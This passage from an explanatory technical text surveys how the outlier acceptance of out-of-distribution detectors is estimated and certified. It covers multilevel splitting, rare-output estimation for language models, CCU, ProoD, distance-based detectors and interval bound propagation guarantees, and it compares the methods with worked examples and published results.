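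Each round lowers the estimated share by a factor of ten. If the detector accepts 30% of the inputs after eight rounds, the estimated share is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of the six-input network, which predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds each, while ten billion plain draws missed eight of them. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million weights, using a uniform measure over small changes to a photograph. Its estimates there agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to check.

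These are estimates, and an estimate of zero does not prove that the share is zero. The 10,000 inputs move towards acceptance wherever the score improves gradually, so they can all miss a small accepted region surrounded by inputs that the detector strongly flags. They also need enough steps to spread out after each round, and larger images needed more. Any accepted input that the method finds does prove that the share is above zero. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable where an adversary chooses the inputs.

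The same problem arises with language models, which can produce a harmful output on very rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four methods for estimating how often a model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next, when each token of the input is drawn independently at random. Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

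Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If every input that produces the output is 10,000 times more likely under the new distribution, and 1% of the draws produce it, the estimate is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. The better of these splits the numbers behind each output into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

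Importance sampling was the most accurate on average. Extrapolation with artificial samples came next, and a simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The scoring rule penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work. The penalty was 6.7 points for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen result, but treating the bits as random gives that result a probability of 2^−256. This estimate depends on the assumption that the bits behave randomly, just as the artificial samples depend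 on an assumption of independence.

A claim about a detector needs an upper limit on the share of inputs it accepts, but for an importance-sampling estimate, being unbiased guarantees only a lower limit. By Markov's inequality, dividing the estimate by 100 gives a lower limit on the true share with 99% confidence. The estimate can easily be too low if the new distribution rarely produces the inputs that contribute most to the true share.

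A July 2026 follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applies a form of multilevel splitting to language models over the same range of probabilities. It also proposes a new family of scoring rules, on the grounds that underestimates hide failures while overestimates waste auditing effort.

### A tiny share that contains every kind of outlier

Even a perfect measurement of volume could be useless for images. A detector might accept a 32 by 32 colour image if all 3,072 of its values, scaled from 0 to 1, lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The accepted region is a box with sides of 0.9, so its volume is 0.9^3072, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the whole space. This is a valid certificate that, under the uniform measure, the detector flags all but that fraction of possible images.

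But reducing the contrast of any image by 10% moves it into the box, so the detector accepts a slightly faded copy of every selfie, street scene and page of text. The box leaves out so much volume only because an image drawn uniformly at random has 3,072 values, and a single value near black or white puts it outside the box. The box still contains more than 10^7250 of the roughly 10^7398 possible images.

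Multilevel splitting could give an even more misleading answer. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below e^−250, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. With that cut-off, the method should report that this detector accepts no inputs.

If an outlier source gives no region more than C times the probability that M gives it, and C is known, then the miss rate for that source is at most C times the accepted share. For a source of faded selfies, all of which lie in the box, C would have to be at least 3 × 10¹⁴⁰, and the limit would be 100%. The certificate is therefore useful only for sources that resemble M, and samples from a uniform M are noise.

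### Measuring a few meaningful factors

One response is to choose a better measure. The ACAS Xu networks take as input five physical quantities that describe two aircraft, so a share of the input space is a share of possible encounters. A box that leaves out a tenth of each of the five ranges fills 59% of the space, which is much closer to what one would expect.

A program can also render images from a few settings. For the food classifier, a tester could render faces from five settings, such as the distance to the camera, the angle of the head and the brightness of the room, and define M as uniform over the settings. Wu and Hilton make a similar suggestion for text, with a separate generative model supplying the inputs. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) found that the choice of reference points also matters when training a detector.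 The researchers trained classifiers to separate real data from artificial points, and got the best results when they sampled the artificial points on a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

With a measure on factors, the tester has what was missing for outliers in general, a known source to draw from. If the detector flags 299 faces rendered from random settings, it flags at least 99% of the factor space with 95% confidence. (A grid over the factors is an alternative to random draws.)

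The claim covers only faces that the program can draw. A real selfie may contain a hand, a hat or a blur that none of the five settings produces, and the detector may react to something artificial in the rendering. As with detectors A and B, the choice of units matters, because measuring brightness on a different scale would give dark rooms a different weight. The undetected 1% could consist entirely of faces in dark rooms, which might be where users take most of their selfies. The miss rate on selfies is at most 10% if real selfies match the renderings and no part of the factor space is more than ten times as likely among selfies as under M, but the supplier would have to defend both assumptions.

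## Proving that a detector flags inputs far from its training data

A detector that accepts only a tiny share of the input space can still accept every outlier of some kind, so a supplier may prefer a claim that covers every input in some region. An obvious choice is the region far from the training data. An ordinary neural network usually becomes more confident as inputs move away from the data, even though distant inputs should be the easiest outliers to detect. A proof therefore needs either a classifier with a different design or a detector that measures distance directly.

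### Why confidence rises far from the data

Many image classifiers, including ResNet-50, are ReLU networks, in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is affine, meaning it equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input value. Some regions extend to infinity.

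Suppose a food classifier receives a single number x, with salads near −3 and pizzas near 3. Its logits are max(0, −x − 1) for salad and max(0, x − 1) for pizza, which gives three regions: below −1, from −1 to 1, and above 1. Above 1, the salad logit stays at 0 while the pizza logit keeps growing. The softmax confidence is therefore 88% at x = 3, among the training pizzas, but 99.99% at x = 10, where there are no training data. The energy score fails too, because it falls from −2.1 at x = 3 to −9.0 at x = 10, and a lower score is supposed to mean that an input is more like the training data.

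Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost every direction. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is affine on each. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx therefore eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There, the logit of category k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k for some fixed v_k and a_k. The gap between the logit of the category with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ and every other logit grows linearly with α, which drives that category's confidence toward 100%.

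The theorem assumes that no two categories have the same v_k within a region. The middle region of the example breaks this condition because both logits are constant there, but scaled inputs soon leave that region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break the condition in all the regions that extend to infinity. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only delays the rise in confidence.

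Pixel values have limits, so images can't be scaled up forever, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues scaled up 10,000 images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 28 for one of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had some values above the valid maximum. After the researchers brought these values back into range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four datasets.

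A training method called ACET can reduce the problem by searching near noise images for the ones that make the classifier most confident, and training it to be unsure about them. This cut the share of overconfident valid images to at most 3.4% on three datasets, but only to 50% on house numbers. ACET can't change the behaviour at infinity, which follows from the network's architecture.

### Adding a density for outliers

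Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, change the architecture. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models to the classifier, one for ordinary inputs and one for outliers. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves. The probability of category y becomes

[p(y|x) p_in(x) + (λ/M) p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)],

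where p(y|x) is the network's softmax probability, M is the number of categories and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. If p_in is much larger than p_out, the result is close to the network's own answer. If p_out is much larger, every category gets a probability of about 1/M, whatever the network's answer is.

For the classifier with one input, let p_in consist of two bells of width 1 at −3 and 3, and let p_out be one bell of width 5 at 0. The highest probability is then:

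| x | Network alone | With CCU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 50% |

The guarantee requires the Gaussians in the outlier density p_out to be wider than those in p_in, the density of ordinary inputs. A Gaussian of width σ falls off with distance D as exp(−D²/2σ²), so the ratio r = p_in/p_out approaches zero as D grows. The confidence is at most (1/M)(1 + (M − 1)r/λ). With ten categories (M = 10) and λ = 1, it can't exceed 11% once r is below 1/90. Meinke and Hein fit p_out to a large collection of web images, but the guarantee holds even if these images represent real outliers poorly, because it depends only on the fitted densities.

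The 11% limit can apply to inputs that aren't very far from the training data. Suppose the ordinary and outlier densities are each a single Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with the same centre, and the outlier Gaussian is twice as wide. If σ is the ordinary Gaussian's standard deviation in each dimension, the limit applies at about 75σ or more from the centre, while ordinary inputs typically lie about 55σ from it.

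Meinke and Hein also state a general formula for how far an input must be from the nearest training example. The last step of their proof loses a factor of √2 in one term, so the stated distance can be too short. The mistake doesn't affect the limit at infinity or the next guarantee, which doesn't use that formula.

### The guarantee around noise images

CCU can also bound the confidence throughout a perturbation ball. For a ball of radius R, the certifier computes p_in as if every ordinary bell were R closer to the centre of the ball, and p_out as if every outlier bell were R farther away. This gives the highest ratio possible anywhere in the ball. In the example, this proves that the confidence is below 50.01% for every x from 8 to 12.

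Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise for each dataset and found the largest ball around each one in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times an even split. They then ran an attack that searched each ball for the image with the highest confidence. These are the AUCs after the attack, for CCU and for three detectors without guarantees:

| In-distribution data | Softmax confidence | Outlier exposure | ACET | CCU | CCU, guaranteed |
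|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 98.7% |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low confidence to a large collection of outliers. It detects unaltered noise with an AUC of at least 98.8% on these datasets, but the attack defeats it completely. The last column assumes that CCU's confidence reaches the proven limit in every ball. The value in that column is lower for CIFAR-10 because 5.3% of the ordinary test images have a confidence below that limit.

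The comparison favours CCU, since Meinke and Hein chose the balls by what CCU could certify. The balls contained no training or test images, but results on them are weak evidence about performance on outliers that people are likely to upload. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and unaltered CIFAR-100 images as outliers, CCU's AUC was 94.2%, slightly below the 95.3% of outlier exposure, and CCU gave no guarantee. Meinke and Hein later co-wrote a paper explaining that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough to give guarantees for outliers close to the in-distribution images.

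Noise is far from photographs under CCU's distance, ‖C^(−1/2)(x − y)‖, where C is the covariance of the ordinary images. This distance gives more weight to directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the random differences between neighbouring pixels in noise count heavily.

The same weighting makes CCU's guarantees vacuous for the usual kind of attack, which may change every pixel value by a small amount. A change of 0.01 in each of 3,072 values has a total length of only 0.55, but CCU can weight one direction 1,000 times as heavily as another. A ball that contains every such change must be large enough for the most heavily weighted direction, so it extends too far in the other directions for the bound to exclude high confidence. For a CCU model trained on CIFAR-10, the proven upper limit on confidence around uniform noise averaged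 100%.

### A limit without density models

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, remove overconfidence at infinity by constraining the signs of a few weights. Their system, ProoD, has a second ReLU network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that an input is ordinary. The final probability of category y is q(x)p(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/M, so the confidence approaches 1/M as q(x) approaches zero. (The discriminator also provides guarantees close to a given outlier, which need a different proof.)

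The discriminator computes q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))), where

g(x) = b − w₁a₁(x) − … − w_m a_m(x).

The numbers a_j(x) are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which can't be negative. The training procedure keeps every w_j positive, so all the weights on these outputs are negative. The proof then has three steps:

1. As α grows, αx eventually stays in one region, where each a_j is a straight-line function of α.
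2. A straight line that never goes below zero can't slope downwards, so each a_j either rises forever or stays constant.
3. If at least one a_j rises, g(αx) falls without limit and q(αx) approaches zero.

The theorem requires at least one a_j to rise in the direction of x. For the one-input classifier, a discriminator could use a₁ = max(0, x − 4), a₂ = max(0, −x − 4) and g = 3 − a₁ − a₂. At x = 10, this gives q = 5% and reduces the confidence from 99.99% to 52%. Without a₂, no a_j would rise as x falls, and the classifier would remain overconfident about very negative inputs.

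To check the condition, Meinke and colleagues searched from 100 starting points for directions in which q stays high, and q fell to zero in every direction they found. This is good evidence but not a proof, because the search could have missed a direction. The constraint on the weights seems to have little effect on accuracy. ProoD classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the same type of classifier trained with outlier exposure alone.

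The theorem's guarantee may not cover any valid image, though, because it gives no distance from the training data at which the confidence must fall, and two valid images of 32 by 32 pixels are never more than √3072, or about 55, apart. CCU's bound is more useful because a certifier can calculate it for any valid image.

### Raising an alarm by distance

A simpler detector stores the training set and flags any input farther than a distance τ from every stored example. By construction, it catches all such inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's result for separated supports relies on this rule, which detects every real outlier if they are all more than τ from every ordinary input.

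The cost is false alarms on ordinary inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. Suppose that N cells, each no wider than τ, cover all the ordinary inputs. A new ordinary input can cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no training example. For a cell with probability p and a training set of n independent examples, the chance that a new input lands in the cell and no training example does is p(1 − p)^n. This is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the cells gives

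expected false alarm rate ≤ N/(en).

About 7.4N training examples are therefore enough to keep the expected rate below 5%. The smallest possible N is called the covering number.

To see how N grows, let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one value, and let τ be 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten cells cover one value, 100 cover two, and 10^d cover d. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the number of training examples needed to accept 95% of ordinary inputs when those inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Each example covers at most 0.2^d of the space, so the bound is 0.95 × 5^d.

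| Number of values | Cells | Examples that are always enough | Minimum if inputs are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 740 | 24 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 740,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 74 billion | 9.3 million |
| 3,072 | 10^3072 | about 10^3073 | about 10^2147 |

Photographs don't fill the space evenly, so the true requirement is lower. If ordinary images varied in only five independent ways, the number of cells would grow roughly as it does for five values. Nobody knows how many independent ways images from a real source vary, but the supplier doesn't need that number to run the detector. The supplier can measure the false alarm rate on a sample of new ordinary images and adjust τ until the rate is acceptable.

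A larger τ weakens the claim about outliers, and for raw pixels it can make the claim nearly useless. If two photographs have unrelated patterns but the same contrast and average grey, the squared straight-line distance between them is the sum of their squared distances from a plain grey image. With 3,072 values and a standard deviation of 0.25, each photograph is about 14 from plain grey and about 20 from the other. A detector that accepts new food pictures at a distance of 20 from the nearest training picture must also accept plain grey. It would accept a faded selfie too, because reducing the contrast brings the selfie closer to every food picture with an unrelated pattern.

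### Measuring distance between features

Most distance detectors avoid this problem by comparing features instead of pixels. The same proof works for features, so a detector can provably flag every input whose features are more than a set distance from those of every training example. A network can also place pictures of the same dish close together in feature space, which reduces the number of cells.

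But the guarantee now concerns features, and very different inputs can have the same features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. If the two logits of the classifier with one input are used as features, every x from −1 to 1 has the features (0, 0). If a single training example falls in that range, the detector accepts the whole range. For the food classifier, a picture of a round road sign might have the features of a pizza if the network has learned to respond only to certain shapes and colours.

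A common remedy is to require that the features h(x) keep distances within limits:

K_L ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − y‖.

A bi-Lipschitz constraint keeps the distance between two inputs' features between K_L and K_U times the distance between the inputs themselves. The lower limit K_L prevents collapse, because an input more than τ from every training example has features more than K_L τ from those of every training example. An alarm threshold of K_L τ in feature space therefore flags every input farther than τ in the original space. The upper limit K_U helps reduce false alarms by keeping the features of similar inputs close together.

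Some networks can provably satisfy the constraint. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) considers blocks that add a correction to their input, h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor of c, where c < 1, then K_L is at least 1 − c and K_U is at most 1 + c. Developers control c with spectral normalization, which rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch distances. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses this method because it is simple and hardly changes the network or its training.

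These limits multiply from block to block. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, K_L is 0.5^10, or about 1/1,000, and K_U is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the threshold provably flags every input farther than τ from the training data, acceptance is guaranteed only for inputs within about τ/59,000 of a training example. The detector may accept many other inputs, but the constraint doesn't guarantee that.

Practical networks usually lack the strict guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* reports that most work in this area gets better results when c is above 1, where the proof no longer applies. Many networks also shrink the image as it passes through the layers, which can make images that differ only in fine detail indistinguishable. The paper proves a weaker result for the blocks themselves, which is that under fairly mild conditions they preserve distances between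 blurred versions of their inputs.

Even a strict constraint preserves only the distance the designer chose for the inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. If it is the distance between pixels, a faded selfie can be closer to a food classifier's training pictures than a new picture of a pizza is. A good classifier should also ignore changes in lighting or position that alter many pixels, but a constraint with a large K_L prevents this.

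*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes applying the constraint to semantic distance, meaning how different two inputs are in content. This would be a better basis for a claim about selfies, but nobody has a formula for semantic distance that a proof could use. The framework also proposes testing chosen features for collapse, but these tests cover only the features chosen.

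Measured performance follows the same pattern. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that feature distance works well on images of textures but less well on nature photographs, which are closer to ImageNet in feature space. It attributes part of the weakness to training images with extreme features. These images are especially a problem for a detector that accepts everything near any stored example. For instance, one training picture showing mostly a hand and very little food could make the detector accept other pictures of hands.

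## Bounding the score around known outliers

A guarantee based on distance from the training data doesn't cover outliers that resemble that data, such as a photograph of an animal that an animal classifier never learned. To cover these, a supplier can take a collected outlier and prove that the detector flags every image in the perturbation ball around it. The ball contains every image made by changing each pixel value by no more than the ball's radius, such as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

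Changes this small are hardly visible, but they can defeat a detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a chimpanzee photograph and classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories but none for chimpanzees. A classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly had low confidence on the photograph, but an attack found an altered copy within a distance of 0.01 that made it overconfident. They proved that a classifier trained with their own method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), keeps its confidence below 22.7% for every image within that distance, where the lowest possible confidence with ten categories is 10%.

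### Interval bound propagation

The proof uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. For an image x and radius ε, the limits start at x − ε and x + ε. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each of the layer's inputs a lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Let W⁺ be the weights W with every negative entry set to zero, and W⁻ the same with every positive entry set to zero. The limits after the layer are

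upper = ReLU(W⁺u + W⁻l + b)

lower = ReLU(W⁺l + W⁻u + b).

A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, and a negative weight when its input is at the lower limit. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives valid limits on its output. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network a few times.

Take a network with two inputs and the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Around the point (0.5, 0.5), with a radius of 0.1, IBP works as follows:

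1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 0.2. The same limits hold for ReLU(x₂ − x₁).
3. The sum lies between 0 and 0.4.

The true maximum is 0.2, because the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂. IBP adds the highest values of the two terms, but the terms can't both be positive at the same point, since one requires x₁ to be larger and the other x₂. A detector that raised an alarm whenever this output was below 0.3 would flag every point in the ball, but IBP couldn't prove that.

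The error grows with depth because each layer starts from limits that may already be too wide. Suppose every layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, with biases large enough that ReLU changes nothing. After eight layers the pair is back where it started, apart from a constant, so its true range is no wider than at the input. But the range IBP computes grows by a factor of √2 at each layer, so it is 16 times too wide after eight.

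For an ordinary image classifier, the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) are usually too wide to prove anything. A developer can include the bounds in training, so that the network learns weights for which IBP gives tighter ones.

### Training a classifier on its own bounds

GOOD uses the classifier's confidence as the detector's score and raises an alarm when it is low. A certificate therefore needs an upper limit on the confidence throughout the ball. If f_k is the logit of category k, the confidence in that category is 1/Σ exp(f_l − f_k), where the sum runs over all categories l. IBP gives an upper limit d_kl on each difference f_k − f_l, and the confidence anywhere in the ball is then at most

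max over k of 1 / Σ exp(−d_kl).

Bitterwolf and colleagues subtract the weights of the two logits before applying IBP to the last layer, which avoids some of the error. Suppose one logit is 3a and another is 3a − 1, with a between 0 and 1. Separate limits on the two logits would allow a difference of up to 4, but subtracting first shows the difference is always 1. With ten categories, a limit of 4 on every difference proves only that confidence is below 86%, while a limit of 1 proves it is below 24%.

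Training minimises the usual classification loss on ordinary images plus, for each training outlier, the term log(D²/2 + 1), where D is the largest of the limits d_kl. Early in training, D can be large enough to overwhelm the rest of the loss, so the logarithm damps it. Once D is small, the term is close to D²/2. The radius and this term's weight also start small and increase gradually, because otherwise the network can end up assigning uniform probabilities to every image.

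The training outliers were 50 million small web images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of CIFAR-10's categories remained. A network can't have low confidence on those pictures and high confidence on similar CIFAR-10 pictures, so training lowers its confidence on both. The quantile variant of GOOD reduces this problem. In each batch, it applies the worst-case loss only to the outliers with the lowest bounds and uses the loss on the unaltered image for the others. GOOD80 applies the worst-case loss to 80% of the outliers, and GOOD100 applies it to all of them.

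### Guaranteed and adversarial AUC

Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise the bounds for many outliers with two versions of the AUC. The guaranteed AUC replaces each test outlier's score with the proven worst case over its ball, while the adversarial AUC uses the worst score that an attack found in the ball. Both leave the scores of the ordinary images unchanged. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two, because an attack can miss the worst image in a ball and a proven bound can be loose.

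As an example, take the five outliers from the food classifier's ten pictures, with a higher score again meaning more outlying. The last two columns are also invented:

| Outlier | Score | Lowest score an attack found | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax fruit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dog biscuits | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Selfie | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Street scene | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
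| Page of text | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The food pictures scored 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.75. The original scores give an AUC of 72%, the attack reduces it to 64%, and the proven limits give 52%. The true worst-case AUC is therefore between 52% and 64%.

If the detector raises an alarm at scores of 0.50 or above, it provably flags every image in the balls around the street scene and the page of text. The guarantee fails for the selfie because the attack found an altered copy that scores 0.42. The detector misses the wax fruit and the dog biscuits even without an attack.

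### What GOOD could prove

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested GOOD on outlier datasets not used in training. They computed the guaranteed AUC on whole test sets, but the adversarial AUC on only up to 1,000 images from each, because the attacks took a lot of computation. The table compares GOOD with ordinary training, outlier exposure (which uses unaltered outliers) and ACET (which uses outliers altered by an attack). SVHN is the dataset of house numbers.

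| Training | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers (radius 0.01): AUC | Adversarial | Guaranteed | SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as outliers (radius 0.03): AUC | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
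| GOOD100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The zeros mean that IBP proved nothing useful about those networks, which may still be robust. ACET held up better than GOOD80 under attack on CIFAR-10, but that result depends on how strong the attack was, and later attacks broke some published models trained in this way. An attack reduced outlier exposure to 11.0%, well below GOOD80's guaranteed 42.3%, so GOOD80 is provably better than outlier exposure in the worst case on this test.

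Still, 42.3% is a weak guarantee. A detector that gave every image the same score would be immune to attack and have an AUC of 50%, if ties count half. GOOD80 is far more useful than such a detector on unaltered outliers, but its proven limits barely separate the two datasets. Its average confidence was 64% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, but the average proven limit for the CIFAR-100 images was also 64%.

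On SVHN, the guarantees are strong and come with almost no loss of accuracy. GOOD100 classified 96.3% of the house numbers correctly, slightly more than any other method in the table. At twice the training radius, the guaranteed AUC was still 82.9%. House numbers are easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar pictures.

Even on CIFAR-10, GOOD80 kept an accuracy of 90.1%. Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast this with the 71.2% reached by a classifier that uses IBP to prove that small changes to *ordinary* images don't alter its predicted class. A classifier has to respond to differences between ordinary images to label them, but it can treat all outliers the same way.

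This flat response also makes attacks less reliable. Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how the confidence changes as each pixel changes. If every unit in some layer outputs zero around an outlier, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing the image, even if a high-confidence image lies elsewhere in the ball. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the same GOOD80 network and got an adversarial AUC of 63.9% on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 48.2% in the original tests. The two teams may have used different samples of 1,000 images, but that could hardly explain a 16-point gap. The later attack probably missed many of the worst images that the earlier attacks had found.

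A high AUC on unaltered outliers doesn't imply a good guarantee either. GOOD100, trained on handwritten digits, had an AUC of 99.0% on handwritten letters, although it was not trained on any letters. Its guaranteed AUC on letters was 3.3% at the large radius of 0.3 that Bitterwolf and colleagues used for digits.

### Moving the proof to a second network

In GOOD, a single network must both classify well and have tight bounds, which rules out the deep networks that classify best. The number of logit differences also grows with the square of the number of categories. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD's training method on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

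ProoD needs bounds only for its discriminator, the small network that also gives it its guarantee far from the training data. The classifier's own confidence can't be more than 1, so with K categories the combined confidence anywhere in a ball is at most

((K − 1)/K) × Q + 1/K,

where Q is the highest value that IBP allows in that ball for q, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an input is ordinary. With ten categories and Q = 0.2, the limit is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%. It holds even if an attack makes the classifier completely confident, so the classifier can be any network at all.

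Meinke and colleagues build the system in three steps:

1. They train the discriminator, whose output before conversion to a probability is g. The loss is log(1 + exp(−g(x))) for an ordinary image x and log(1 + exp(G(z))) for an outlier z, where G(z) is IBP's upper limit on g in the ball around z.
2. They add a constant Δ to g.
3. They keep the discriminator fixed and train the classifier with outlier exposure, using the combined probabilities.

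The constant Δ is needed because the first step treats ordinary images and worst-case outliers as equally common, so q is low even for many ordinary images. A Δ of 3 corresponds to about 20 ordinary images for every outlier. Adding Δ improves detection of unaltered outliers but weakens the guarantee. In the example with Q = 0.2, adding 3 to g raises Q to 0.83 and the limit on the confidence from 28% to 85%. Meinke and colleagues used training outliers to choose the Δ that gave the best guaranteed AUC without making ordinary detection worse than with outlier exposure alone.

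The discriminator has five layers and takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network. Ten designs of various sizes gave similar guarantees, so a larger discriminator would probably not help. All results in the table use a radius of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal.

| Ordinary images | Outliers | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Guaranteed AUC, discriminator alone |
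|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% | 89.3% |

The adversarial and guaranteed figures are less than one point apart in every row, so a more precise proof method could raise these guarantees only slightly. Any larger improvement would require a more robust detector.

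Meinke and colleagues believe the Restricted ImageNet results were the first worst-case guarantees for outliers on high-resolution images. These guarantees are better than those on CIFAR-10, perhaps because nine types of animal are easier to tell from aircraft than CIFAR-10's categories are from CIFAR-100's. Flowers are harder to tell from the animals, since some of the animal photographs show insects on flowers.

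The discriminator alone has better guarantees than the whole system, but it is much worse at detecting unaltered outliers, with an AUC of 72.6% on SVHN when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data. The whole system loses some of the guarantee because the proof assumes that an attack has made the classifier fully confident in its prediction for the outlier. An in-distribution image with lower classifier confidence can then look more outlying than the altered outlier. A larger Δ makes this more common because it pushes q towards 1 for both images, so their ranking depends on the classifier's confidence.

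A supplier can also add a discriminator to an existing classifier without retraining it. The classifier's answers stay the same, because the combination never changes which category has the highest probability. On Restricted ImageNet with flowers as outliers, the guaranteed AUC without retraining was 50.1% instead of 57.5%.

### Guarantees at a fixed threshold

A buyer needs to know how many altered outliers would get past the detector at the chosen threshold. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ProoD then missed 9.1% of unaltered house-number images, but practically all of them got past it once the attack had altered them. The guarantee is therefore worthless at this threshold, even though the guaranteed AUC is 53.3%.

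The two figures are compatible because an altered house number still counts towards the AUC if it looks more outlying than some of the ordinary images. For example, if it looks more outlying than 53 out of 100 ordinary images, a threshold that lets 95 of them pass also lets the house number pass.

Meinke and colleagues concluded that no method at the time, including ProoD, could give useful bounds on the error rate at a fixed threshold. Their results include some weak bounds for the discriminator alone. On Restricted ImageNet, with 5% false alarms, the discriminator provably flags the whole ball around 35% of the flower images and 36% of the car images.

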